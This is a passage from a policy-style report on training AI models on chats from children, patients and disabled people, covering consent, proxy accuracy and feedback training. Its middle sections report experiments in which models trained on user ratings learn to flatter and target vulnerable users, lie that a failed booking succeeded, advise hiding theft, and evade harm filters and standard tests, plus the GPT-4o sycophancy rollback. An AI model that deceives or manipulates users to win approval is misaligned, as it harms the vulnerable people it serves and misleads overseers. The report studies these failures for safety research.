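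Parents can also overestimate how much young people use AI for companionship. *What Kids and Families Think About AI Across the EU* (Della Volpe, Arthur and colleagues, 2026) found that in Denmark, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain, 20% of parents thought young people used AI this way, but only 5% of teenagers said they did. Parents seem to have been asked about young people in general, so the result may be weak evidence of how well they know their own child.

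Parents of younger children may also be guessing about what their children share with AI tools. *One click too many?* (2026), from the UK's privacy regulator, the ICO, describes a February 2026 survey of 1,000 UK parents of 4- to 11-year-olds. In the survey, 22% said their child had shared personal information, such as health details, with AI tools. That figure includes only what parents had noticed, and 21% of parents had never talked to their children about online privacy.

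Fewer surveys ask about data collection or training. Education Week (2026) reports that 39% of 2,290 US mothers did not know that AI tools collected children's data, or did not know how. CyberInsider reports on a survey by DuckDuckGo, a search company that competes on privacy, in which 53% of respondents did not know that their chats might be used for training, or were unsure. Once told, 58% were uncomfortable with it.

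The closest study of what parents would allow is *Research on public attitudes towards the use of AI in education* (2024), from the UK's technology ministry, DSIT. Researchers spent four to six hours with each of 72 parents and 36 pupils aged 11 to 18. They explained how AI tools learn from examples, then asked when it would be acceptable to use pupils' schoolwork and data to improve such tools.

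By the end, most participants would have agreed to the use of anonymised work and data, but they still expected to be asked first. They trusted schools to decide and hardly trusted technology companies. They could accept a company profiting from better educational tools, but considered it misuse to build products for other purposes with pupils' data. By that standard, training a general chatbot on pupils' data would need separate permission.

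Parents of children with special educational needs or disabilities more specifically feared that a future employer or benefits office might learn about their child's condition. The study concerned schoolwork, and parents would presumably worry more about private chats. Participants also received hours of explanation, which people don't get from a sign-up screen.

Parents want more control than most products give them. *Protected, Not Restricted* (National Parents Union, 2026) reports a May 2026 poll of 1,527 US parents, in which 87% wanted schools to tell them if a child's information or work was shared with AI. The National Parents Union campaigns on the issue, but the result is consistent with the UK study. In the same poll, 83% wanted the law to let parents see their child's conversations with chatbots, which many teenagers would probably resist.

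### What young people want

In the UK study, parents generally wanted to decide for children under 16, while some pupils thought they should have the final say from 13 or 16. Legal ages of consent vary over a similar range. Pupils were also more relaxed than their parents about sharing data.

In a Canadian survey reported in *Privacy Ethics Alignment in AI*, Barthwal, Campbell and Shrestha (2025) asked 151 people aged 16 to 19 and 127 parents and educators to rate statements from 1 to 5. The young people were less comfortable than the adults with sharing data (2.83 compared with 3.40) and gave parents' rights over young people's data a lower score (2.52 compared with 3.39). The questions were loosely worded and differed between groups, so these gaps are weak evidence.

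The two studies may not conflict. A pupil can be happy for a school tool to be trained on her maths homework but object to a company keeping her searches. Neither study shows what a nine-year-old understands about AI training.

### Patients' willingness to share

Patients' willingness to share data depends heavily on who would receive it. In one German survey, *Health data sharing in Germany*, about 43% would share health data with public research institutions, but 66% would refuse to share it with technology companies. In an earlier German telephone survey of 1,308 adults, *Sharing health data for research purposes*, 91% would share anonymised data with German universities, but only 30% with drug companies.

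In *Perspectives of Black, Latinx, Indigenous, and Asian Communities on Health Data Use*, a survey of 199 people in the US, 64% were comfortable with their medical information being used to build AI tools, but 91% wanted to be told and 83% thought they should be paid.

*Commercial or industrial use of mental health data for research*, guidance written with a UK patient group, cites evidence that people who have had a mental health condition are on average more willing to share mental health data for research. *Exploring the Views of Young People* surveyed more than 1,700 young people, some with a history of self-harm. About 68% strongly agreed that researchers should use mental health data to understand mental illness, and 77% strongly agreed that people should have a right to opt out.

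About 11% also strongly agreed that they would be less likely to use the health service for mental health care if they knew it shared their data with researchers. If chatbot users react similarly, training on their chats could discourage some from asking for help, and their problems would then be missing from the data.

Almost all these surveys are about medical records, which clinicians write, rather than chatbot conversations. The reaction to Crisis Text Line suggests that people also care what their conversations are used for. Fesl, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives on Health Data Sharing Among Patients*, note a lack of qualitative research on data sharing among vulnerable groups, including people with mental illness.

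In the experiment reported in *Trust by Context, Not by Design?* (2026), 205 Swiss residents talked to a chatbot and then decided whether to donate their chat data to develop open-source AI for public use. Nearly everyone agreed, whether or not they saw a dashboard that let them set conditions. Those who had the dashboard used it to limit the purpose, storage and retention of their data, which they could not have done with a single yes-or-no button.

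The researchers suggest that people agreed so readily partly because many did not regard their anonymised queries as personal. The re-identification experiments show that this belief is sometimes wrong. Some donors may therefore have underestimated the risk when they consented.

More choice can also raise the number of people who agree. *Health data sharing attitudes towards primary and secondary use of data*, a systematic review, describes an experiment that randomly assigned 2,601 US adults to different forms of consent for a health study. Of those asked for one broad permission, 64% were willing to take part, compared with 72 to 75% in the groups that could choose study by study, pick from a menu or change their minds later.

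### Disabled people as contributors of data

Disabled people often have little influence over data collected from them. *Cripping AI* (2026) argues that AI projects treat them as passive objects of protection, who supply training data or late feedback but don't help decide how developers collect, interpret and use the data. *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation* (2026) cites VizWiz, a large dataset collected from blind people and labelled by sighted crowd workers. The paper describes an alternative in which people who stutter help write the rules for labelling recordings of stuttered speech.

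Consent can be difficult even for an adult who understands what training means. *Contributing to Accessibility Datasets* (2023) studied blind people deciding whether to share images they had taken for a research study. They may not be able to check whether an image shows, for example, a letter with an address on it. A man with a learning disability would have a similar problem if a company asked him to approve two years of chats that he could not easily reread.

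The blind participants were also wary of sharing their age, gender and race, partly for safety and partly because they didn't see how it would improve the technology. Developers need such details to check whether a system works for groups such as older blind women. But the same details make people in a small population easier to re-identify, so the participants had good reason to ask for an explanation.

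For *Designing an Online Infrastructure for Collecting AI Data From People With Disabilities* (2021), Park, Bragg and colleagues interviewed disabled people, then ran a survey in which people uploaded example files through an online portal. This kind of test can reveal when people are willing to contribute but cannot complete the process, which an ordinary survey would miss. *Disability data futures* (2024) describes such barriers as one reason datasets leave disabled people out.

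Kamikubo, Dwivedi and Kacorri reviewed 137 datasets collected from disabled and older people over 35 years, and describe such data as scarce. Kamikubo (2022) adds in *Facilitating Sharing and Re-use of Accessibility Datasets* that ethical and privacy concerns significantly limit the reuse of existing datasets. A new project may therefore have to ask the same small community for data again.

### How well proxies know what someone wants

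Most evidence on the accuracy of proxies comes from medicine. In 2006 Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies in which researchers asked patients which treatments they would want if they could not make decisions, for example in a coma after a stroke. The researchers separately asked each patient's proxy to predict the answers. According to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, the studies compared 19,526 pairs of answers from 2,595 pairs of patients and proxies.

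The proxies predicted correctly 68% of the time. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate* notes that proxies chosen by patients did no better than those assigned by law, and that discussing treatment beforehand did not significantly help. A later review of studies involving dementia and similar conditions, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a median accuracy of 71%, with results from 33% to 100%. Two of the studies it covers, however, found that proxies predicted better after hearing about the patient's preferences or values.

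These percentages can overstate how well proxies predict patients' choices, because two people will often agree by chance if most people want the same thing. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* illustrates this with four stroke decisions put to 200 pairs of patients and proxies. Two were about joining a clinical trial, including an adaptive trial, whose design changes as results come in. The last column of the table, calculated from the study's results, shows how often someone would have been right by always giving the patients' more common answer.

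| Decision | Patients who said yes | Proxies who were right | Always giving the more common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug instead of no treatment | 97.5% | 96% | 97.5% |
| Clot removal instead of the drug | 9.5% | 87% | 90.5% |
| Joining a standard trial | 21.5% | 74% | 78.5% |
| Joining an adaptive trial | 58% | 49% | 58% |

Always guessing the more common answer among patients would have been more accurate than relying on the proxies in all four cases. The adaptive trial is probably the closest of the four to AI training, because people disagree more about it and it is partly meant to help others. Of the 100 proxies who said yes to it, 43 were answering for a patient who said no, and of the 100 who said no, 59 were answering for a patient who would have joined.

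Such errors occur partly because proxies cannot entirely put their own wishes aside, as *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced proxies about software that predicts patients' choices. Five would not use it because they based decisions on the patient's best interests rather than the patient's likely choice.

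The 68% figure only partly applies to data use. More than 90% of the scenarios in the 2006 review involved treatment to save or sustain life, on which adults may have long-held views. Many people have never thought about AI training, and their answer may change with the company, the purpose and the wording of the question, leaving a proxy no settled wish to predict. A young child may have no relevant wish, so a parent can only judge what is good for the child. Nobody seems to have tested how well parents or carers predict a person's choice about AI training.

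### When training mainly benefits other people

Parents may normally take risks with a child's data for the child's benefit, as when they let a doctor share test results with a specialist. Training AI on a child's conversations is harder to justify this way, because the child gets the chatbot's answers whether or not the company trains on the conversations, and any improvement mostly benefits other users and the company.

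A parent could reply that children often do things for others, and that a small risk is worth taking for a chatbot that responds better to children. Research ethics rules allow something similar, within limits. US rules normally let parents enrol a child in a study that offers the child no direct benefit only if the risk is minimal or slightly higher. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for medical research, sets a similar limit on such studies when participants cannot consent, and also requires the study to aim to help the group they belong to.

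By that standard, a parent could probably allow a company to use one carefully redacted question about homework. Using a year of a teenager's conversations about her illness to train a model directly would be much harder to defend, because long histories can identify people so well and repetition encourages memorisation. A company could argue that using chats from children with epilepsy meets the group condition because it might help other children with epilepsy, but not if it used the chats to write better advertisements.

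### Chats that the consenting parent hasn't seen

The 14-year-old with narcolepsy told the chatbot that her parents didn't know she had stopped her tablets. Her parents can't know what they are agreeing to release for training unless they read her chats, but then they would learn what she wanted to hide. Parents reading the chats could endanger a teenager who has written about abuse at home.

Parents who know only the kind of data involved can give reasonably well-informed consent for a toy that teaches spelling. But parents who don't know that their daughter uses a chatbot for emotional support will misjudge even the kind of data. Requiring her signature as well as theirs would help only if she could refuse without having to tell them why.

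*Understanding Generative AI Risks for Youth* (2025) used a workable arrangement for collecting teenagers' chats. Parents gave permission first, and the researchers then interviewed each teenager alone. The teenagers downloaded their own chat histories and sent them through a secure folder, which produced 344 chat logs from 11 people. A company could copy much of this by letting teenagers choose which conversations to donate. It would get far fewer chats than it does by default, and probably not the most private ones.

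### People who cannot consent themselves

Requiring people to consent for themselves would protect them from a careless proxy, but it could exclude those least able to consent. *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities* (2019) asked whether informed consent is possible for people with some types of intellectual disability and, if not, how else developers could treat them fairly.

Supported decision-making would let many of these people decide for themselves. For those who still can't, a developer could accept a proxy's permission on stricter terms: the risk must be low, the purpose must be to help people with the same disability, and the developer must stop immediately if the person shows distress or reluctance. Such permission would justify a small, supervised project much more easily than default training on everything the person types.

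*From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) proposes that an assembly set the terms of consent collectively. A data protection authority would invite a random selection of people who had agreed to a use of data and people who had refused it. One of the paper's examples is training AI on photos that people uploaded to websites. An assembly that included disabled people and carers could negotiate what data is used for and how long it is kept, which no single user can do. It could not tell whether a particular person would mind strangers reading their chats, so that person or their proxy would still need the right to refuse.

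### Assent and what it requires

Assent is the agreement of someone who cannot give legally valid consent. Research with children usually needs both the child's assent and a parent's permission. According to *Why children’s research assent matters*, researchers should seek assent from any child capable of giving it, and the World Health Organization recommends involving children from about the age of seven. Researchers must always respect a refusal, and they should not treat the absence of a refusal as agreement. An AI training setting that is on by default does not meet this standard, because it counts anyone who has not turned it off as having agreed.

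The same paper cites parents' reports that up to a third of school-aged children had no part in the decision to join a randomised trial. A willing child may also understand very little. *Children's participation in assent to paediatric oncology research*, a study of children with cancer, their siblings and their parents, warns that willingness doesn't prove meaningful assent, and describes assent as a continuing process. For a chatbot, that might mean a short explanation in words the child understands, repeated every few months, with an easy way to say no.

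Hospitals don't always ask for consent before patient records are reused. However, *The pediatric AI readiness framework* explains that developers who reuse children's de-identified records are usually subject to institutional review, data-use agreements and privacy law. A review board can reject a project, and a data-use agreement limits what the recipient may do. A chatbot company that skips consent without accepting similar outside control can't cite hospitals as a precedent.

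*Mass Spectrometry-Based Metabolomics in Pediatric Health and Disease* explains that boards can also waive parental permission where it is not a reasonable requirement, such as for children in care, if the children are protected in another way. An independent advocate could protect a child whose chats are about her parents.

### Asking again at adulthood

A parent gives permission for a child who will later be able to decide for herself. *Who Is in the Room?* (2026), on recording children's emergency care, argues that retention rules should reflect consequences that can last a lifetime. Under US research guidance, researchers who are still using a participant's identifiable data when she reaches adulthood should generally seek her own consent, unless a review board waives it.

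Chatbot companies could do the same. OpenAI already changes a teenager's account at 18, and could then show her what it has kept and ask whether it may go on using it. *A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children* (2026) recommends dynamic consent, which people can grant, review and withdraw over time, so the company could also ask her before she turns 18. If she doesn't answer at 18, the company should delete the chats, because many people will have abandoned the account or forgotten what they wrote at 12.

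If a child grows up and refuses consent at 18, her refusal will come too late for models the company has already trained. To give her a real choice, the company would have to wait until she was 18 before training on anything she wrote as a child. That would mean storing a 10-year-old's chats for eight years, exposed to leaks, court orders and a change of owner, and by the end of that time they might be too old to be useful. Deleting most children's chats early is probably safer than keeping them so that the adult can decide.

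## Experiments on what models learn from vulnerable users' reactions

Training on users' chats could harm people even if every user had freely consented and nobody could ever trace a chat to its writer. A model can learn a harmful lesson from anonymous data, such as that people in crisis like to be told what they want to hear. Differential privacy would not prevent this, because it does not remove patterns that thousands of people share.

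### Whose reactions the logs contain

Logs over-represent the people who use a chatbot most. Suppose 2% of users each write ten times as many messages as any other user. In a group of 100, those two people write 20 messages for every 98 from the rest, so they supply 20 of every 118 messages, or about 17%.

Ratings may be even more lopsided, because few people give them. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1 to 3% of users rate replies. If the heavy users in the example also rated twice as large a share of the replies they received as other users did, they would supply 29% of the ratings.

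No public figure seems to exist for how many heavy users are vulnerable. Lonely or housebound people have more reason than most to talk to a chatbot every day, but so do programmers. One hint comes from Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), who report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that users of Meta's chatbot left a heart on about 0.1% of its messages. The hearts clustered in conversations about recommendations, personal writing and emotional bonding with the AI.

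Limiting how many conversations each user contributes would reduce the imbalance and protect privacy, and it would not necessarily make the model worse. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* that a model trained on conversations from 1,268 people improved more than one trained on the same amount of data from ten heavy users.

### A chatbot trained on simulated ratings

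*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test of what a model learns from vulnerable users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Another language model wrote about 128,000 opening situations in four settings.

In each round of training, the chatbot replied to a sample of these situations, and a language model playing the user rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot to make thumbs-up replies more likely and thumbs-down replies less likely, then repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising. At first, all the simulated users gave ratings that could reward harmful replies.

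| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Has a problem such as drug use, gambling or theft, and wants approval | Encourage the behaviour |
| Action advice | Is considering something harmful for the first time, such as smoking | Leave out the risks and push the user towards it |
| Booking help | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails where the user can't see it | Lie that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
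| Political questions | Reveals a political view while asking a question | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one conversation, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards was thinking of selling medication from her pharmacy to buy more cards. The trained model called her plan clever and advised her to watch the stock levels so that nobody would notice.

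Not everyone would reward such advice, so the researchers then mixed two kinds of user in the therapy setting. Background notes described some as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and others as independent. Only the first group gave high ratings for encouragement. Even when this group made up 2% of users, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the rest appropriate advice.

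The model learned to treat gullible users differently even when the notes didn't mention gullibility. In a further test, half the users were gullible and the notes differed only in favourite colour, red for the gullible users and blue for the rest. The model learned to encourage the users who liked red, and did so faster than with the original notes. Another version had no notes and both groups opened with identical messages, so the model could only tell them apart by how the conversation developed. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gullible users and 20% of those with the others.

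Masking names and diagnoses in the training data would do little to stop a model from targeting vulnerable users, because it can use any trait that correlates with high ratings for bad advice, including writing style. A deployed chatbot also receives users' messages unmasked.

### Why targeting a small group raises the reward

Companies also pay people to rate replies, but a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its reply. A user who rates a reply also wrote the message it answers, so the model can adapt the reply to that user.

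A small calculation shows the effect. Suppose dependent users give encouragement a 9 and caution a 4, while everyone else gives encouragement a 3 and caution an 8. If 2% of users are dependent and all users write equally often, the average ratings are:

| How the chatbot replies | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 3.12 |
| Cautions everyone | 7.92 |
| Encourages dependent users and cautions the rest | 8.02 |

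Targeting raises the average by only 0.10, which a company watching overall satisfaction might not notice. But training adjusts the model's replies to each kind of message, and in dependent users' conversations, encouragement scores five points higher than caution.

In practice the model may be unsure who is dependent. If p is the probability that a user is dependent, encouragement earns more when:

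> 9p + 3(1 − p) > 4p + 8(1 − p), which means p > 0.5

Suppose 60% of dependent users and 5% of other users write in a pleading tone. If everyone writes equally often, only about 20% of pleading messages come from dependent users, so caution gets more reward. If dependent users write ten times as much as the others, they send 71% of the pleading messages, and encouragement gets more reward. The model would then also encourage other users who plead. Over-representation can therefore determine whether the model learns a bad lesson at all, as well as how strongly it learns it. In this example, a cap on each user's contribution would prevent the bad lesson.

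### Why filtering and safety training helped only partly

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first mixed standard safety examples into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data. General examples of good behaviour probably barely change the reward for encouraging a dependent user.

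The second remedy used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. The team tried four versions, including one that scored harm on a five-point scale and one that used the rejected replies as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

Filtering failed for different reasons in different settings. In therapy talk, the filter caught most of the openly harmful replies, but the chatbot still learned to produce such replies from the borderline ones that got through. In the example above, a dependent user might give a 6 to a reply that merely sympathises with the wish to keep gambling. A filter could reasonably pass that reply, but training on it would still make the model less cautious, because a cautious reply earns only a 4.

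When the model helped users with bookings, the filter stopped it from lying about them, but it learned instead to raise doubts about the trip, for instance with questions about whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather. The filter often missed this, although the researchers had shown it the failed booking and told it that hiding the error was deceptive.

The developer would not have found the harm with standard tests. The harmful models often scored about the same as the original on tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). When only 2% of users were gullible, the difference in scores disappeared. Adding safety examples improved some scores but did not make the therapy model less harmful. To find such a problem, a developer has to read replies to the people it affects, which is difficult if the company has made those people impossible to pick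 out.

### Simulated users and a later replication

The main weakness of the experiment is that a language model played all the users. The researchers also wrote the instructions that made some of them reward bad advice, so the results cannot show how many real people would do so. Some details were plainly artificial, such as a booking tool that kept failing and simulated users who had a good experience after following harmful advice.

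Williams and colleagues reply that the 2% result requires only a small minority of real users to rate this way, which seems plausible. Testing on real people would also have meant giving them dangerous advice. The researchers repeated the training with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, and harmful behaviour rose there too.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), an independent team, later repeated part of the work in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*. They trained 11 models with up to 14 billion weights, using a different training method and every setting except booking help. Half of their simulated users rewarded harmful replies, and models again learned to treat those users worse. Larger models did less harm in therapy conversations but more in the other two settings.

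To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the action-advice setting step by step until it resembled therapy talk. Telling the model that it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between larger size and greater harm. Larger models became less harmful than smaller ones only when the researchers also said explicitly which users were vulnerable and removed differences in writing style. Larger models seem better at responding to an explicit warning that someone is vulnerable, but also better at exploiting a validation-seeking tone, which a general chatbot normally encounters without any such warning.

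Safety training gave more protection here than in the original study, possibly because this method reinforces only replies that the current model already tends to produce. Eshuijs and colleagues report that the protection disappears when a model learns from replies it did not generate. Stored logs mostly contain replies from older models, so training on them directly could be riskier than collecting new reactions to the current model's replies.

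These models are small and several generations old, and the users were simulated. No published study seems to have tested with real users whether a model learns to target vulnerable people.

### The GPT-4o rollback

The evidence about real ratings concerns users in general. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, whose training added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

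The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a brief release could have reached many people in crisis.

In an early assessment, OpenAI said it thought the ratings, together with changes involving ChatGPT's memory of past chats and newer training data, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company published no experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, so the ratings are a likely contributor but not the proven cause. It also did not publish how the update affected vulnerable users.

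OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process when it reviewed the update. In a small trial, users liked the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users' reactions were good. The company later called this the wrong decision and promised to let such concerns block a release even when the figures looked good. The trial was poorly suited to catching the problem because OpenAI had also used the same kind of reaction in training the model.

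### Hearts as a reward at Meta

Han and colleagues ran a more controlled test on users of Meta's chatbot. They trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get a heart, using a million examples, a tenth of which had received one. They then trained three versions of a chatbot using this prediction as a reward, alongside fixed rewards for helpfulness and safety. The versions differed only in the weight given to the prediction. They randomly assigned users to one of the three versions, with at least a million messages for each.

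The version that gave hearts the most weight received them on 0.128% of messages, 28% more than the 0.1% for the version that gave them no weight. The helpfulness score of the most heavily weighted version fell by 16%, and its safety score fell too. The reward model sometimes penalised justified refusals and was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. A filter meant to remove the examples that taught it to penalise refusals helped only slightly.

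Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where lonely people may be especially common. Han and colleagues did not report results for minors, patients or people in distress, so the study can't show whether the extra hearts reflected better support or only more pleasing replies.

The chatbots trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions and said goodbye more often, because users tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation. Asking fewer questions could be dangerous for the bus driver with Fabry disease, since a good adviser would need to know when he last had an infusion. In the simulations by Eshuijs and colleagues, however, asking questions raised the reward in both advice settings. Hearts and simulated ratings are different signals, but the contrast is a reason to be careful about predicting real users' reactions from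 simulated ones.

### How much sycophancy comes from ratings

Two recent studies challenge the idea that users' preferences are the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of open models after each stage of training. After learning to imitate example conversations, but before any training on preferences, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after preference training. Training on preferences raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

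A company that simply stopped using ratings would therefore still have a sycophancy problem. It could also teach a model to flatter users by training it to imitate old chats that contain flattering replies. But Yang and colleagues did not study models trained on live ratings from ordinary users, so their results don't contradict OpenAI's account.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined pairs of replies in three public preference datasets and checked whether the preferred reply agreed more with the user. The overall bias towards agreement was weak. In Chatbot Arena, a site where members of the public compare replies to their own questions, the preferred reply was more agreeable in 28.4% of cases and less agreeable in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 percentage points. Much of this bias was harmless because the user was right.

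The gap in favour of more agreeable replies was much larger, at 23.4 points, when Chatbot Arena users made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. It was also about twice as large in high-stakes conversations as in low-stakes ones. In a dataset from annotators in five countries who were chosen to represent diverse values, the gap for invalid moral claims was −2.3 points, meaning those annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable replies. The two projects also differed in other ways in how they collected their data, but the comparison suggests that people are worse judges of replies to their own mistaken claims.

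*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a theoretical analysis, helps reconcile these findings. It shows that training increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are over-represented among high-reward replies. On that account, ratings of recipes and computer code may do little damage, while ratings from people who want approval for a bad decision do a lot. An average over all conversations could hide that damage.

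### What models gain from users' corrections

Logs record users' reactions in their messages as well as in ratings. Jin and colleagues classified user messages in WildChat and found that 26.5% asked for another attempt and explained what was wrong or missing, while only 1.25% expressed praise. Such corrections contain more information than a thumbs-down.

The team tested two ways to train on such conversations. In the first, a model rewrites its earlier reply in response to the user's complaint, and training favours the rewrite over the original. In the second, used for requests that drew no complaint, the model writes 64 replies, a reward model ranks them using a summary of that user's past preferences, and training favours the highest-ranked reply over the lowest.

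Trained with the first method and a summary of each user's preferences, the model gave replies that an AI judge preferred to ChatGPT's original ones 54.9% of the time, up from 32.5% before this training. Ten human judges preferred both trained models to the untrained one in more than 70% of comparisons. In a separate test on maths and science, average accuracy rose from 26.5% to 31.8%, but for this test the researchers simulated the users who pointed out mistakes.

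Most of the gain depended on cleaning the data. In the tests on users' conversations, the first method improved the model by 23.4 points with a filter to remove poor requests and harmful or inconsistent feedback, but by only 2.5 points without it.

The method from Kleine Buening and colleagues, described earlier, needs no rewriting. It scores each word of the model's reply by how the user's response changes its probability:

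> score = log(probability after seeing the response ÷ probability before)

If a word's probability falls from 40% to 10%, its score is about −1.4, and training makes that word less likely in future. When a user changes the subject, the scores stay close to zero, so the model learns almost nothing from that message.

With 14,000 WildChat conversations chosen because they contained feedback, the method raised one model's score on a general test from 49.3% to 51.9% and its score for following instructions from 83.9% to 85.0%. Conversations picked at random also improved both scores, but by less, and they slightly reduced performance on maths and coding. The improvements are modest, but the method needs no ratings or paid annotators.

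Neither team reports a separate test on children, patients or people in distress. This matters because a user's correction can be wrong. The driver clarified what he meant when he wrote "I was asking about the infusions", but if he had written "stop telling me to call the clinic", the same method could make a future model less likely to give that advice. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot by itself distinguish benign signals from adversarial ones, and that follow-ups may encourage unsafe replies.

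Another risk is that the preference summaries Jin and colleagues use, which help a model adapt to a person who likes short answers, could equally record that someone wants constant reassurance. Such a summary would resemble the background notes in the targeting experiment. Profiles can also cause problems without any new training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching user profile just before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models.

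### Approval, correction, later outcome and expert review

The driver's conversation could teach a model different things depending on which signal the company uses.

| Signal | What it can teach | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Which tone people like, and when a reply has plainly failed | People may reward agreement, or not know that a reply is wrong |
| Correction | What the person meant to ask | People may object to advice they need |
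| Later outcome | Whether the advice helped | People who came to harm may never return |
| Expert review | Errors that the user cannot see | The expert may not know the person's circumstances or what happened next |

A user's approval is least reliable when their judgement is impaired, and a thumbs-up is then very weak evidence that a reply was safe. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for models that serve users' well-being, cites reports of chatbots that kept affirming people's delusions while those people said they were frightened by what they were experiencing.

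Collecting approval from more people would make the data more representative but would not solve this problem. Chang and colleagues tried to learn from users who never rate anything by recording their mouse movements and, through a webcam, where they looked. These signals raised accuracy from about 55% to 64% in predicting which of two replies a person preferred. But someone who has a tremor or uses a screen reader would produce very different signals, and eye tracking would add more sensitive data to the log.

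Later outcomes come closest to measuring what matters. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily, but satisfaction is still a form of approval. Counting how often people return is no better, because dependent users return too. For the driver, the useful outcome is whether he restarted his infusions. The chatbot could ask him a week later, but the company would have to keep the two conversations linked, which makes him easier to identify. Such follow-up would also often miss the people who fared worst.

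Experts can recognise that sleep tips are the wrong answer to a man who has stopped treatment, even if he rates them highly. OpenAI's later work on distress used clinicians for this reason. Clinicians' time is expensive, so companies often use language models as judges instead, but these also have biases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with AI judges. Its rate of inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher when the judges' instructions emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness than when they played those values down.

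The order in which a company applies the signals may matter as much as which ones it chooses. If it adds approval to its other rewards, a reply's high approval score can offset a lower score for safety. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only when a reply already scores well for helpfulness. For health questions, a company could first require replies to be medically sound, then use patients' reactions to choose the clearest or kindest among them. The first check would have to catch subtle harm as well as obvious harm, which the filters in the booking and action-advice experiments often failed to do.

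## Measurements of how models serve groups left out of their training data

Leaving vulnerable users' chats out of training prevents a model from leaking those chats or learning harmful lessons from the users' ratings, but it could also produce a model that serves these users badly. A company that trains on children's or patients' chats to avoid this is relying on three claims: models serve the group worse, data from the group would help, and the data has to come from private chats. Experiments on speech recognition strongly support the first two claims. They offer little support for the third, because the recordings came from research collections, not private conversations.

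### How an average hides a small group

Suppose a chatbot correctly answers 70% of questions from a group that makes up 2% of its users, and 95% of questions from everyone else. If all users ask equally often, its overall accuracy is 0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 70% = 94.5%. People in the group get wrong answers six times as often as other users, but this lowers the overall accuracy the developer sees by only half a percentage point.

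A developer who looks for the gap could still miss it, because a test of 1,000 typical questions would include only about 20 from the group. With so few questions, chance could put the group's score anywhere from 50% to 90%. Measuring the score to within 5 percentage points would take more than 300 questions from the group.

*The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) examined more than 18,000 questions used to test health chatbots and found 73 that mentioned suicidal thoughts and 36 that mentioned self-harm. Most of these came from old forum posts, and only 14 were in tests built around conversations. A model could have failed all 109 and lost less than one percentage point from its overall score.

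### Speech recognition with and without a group's recordings

Researchers have trained the same speech recognition model with and without a group's recordings to isolate the effect of that data. They usually report a word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words the person said. This rate can exceed 100%. In an example from *Meet the winners of the On Top of Pasketti*, Flasterstein, Daley and Moshontz's account of a competition to recognise children's speech, a child said "firetruck" and a model wrote "why do not you wear", an error rate of 500%.

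Google's Project Euphonia collects recordings from people with speech disorders. In *Towards a Single ASR Model That Generalizes to Disordered Speech*, Tobin, Tomanek and Venugopalan (2024) added 1,158 hours of these recordings, from 1,246 people, to about 100,000 hours of other speech that Google used to train a model. They tested the model on 199 other people, using phrases that did not occur in the added recordings.

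The Speech Accessibility Project, run by the University of Illinois with five technology companies, collects similar data. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used 415 hours of speech from 524 people with Parkinson's disease, Down syndrome, cerebral palsy, a history of stroke, or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which gradually paralyses the muscles. The children's competition had more than 515 hours of speech, and its winner tested a model called Parakeet before and after training it on that speech.

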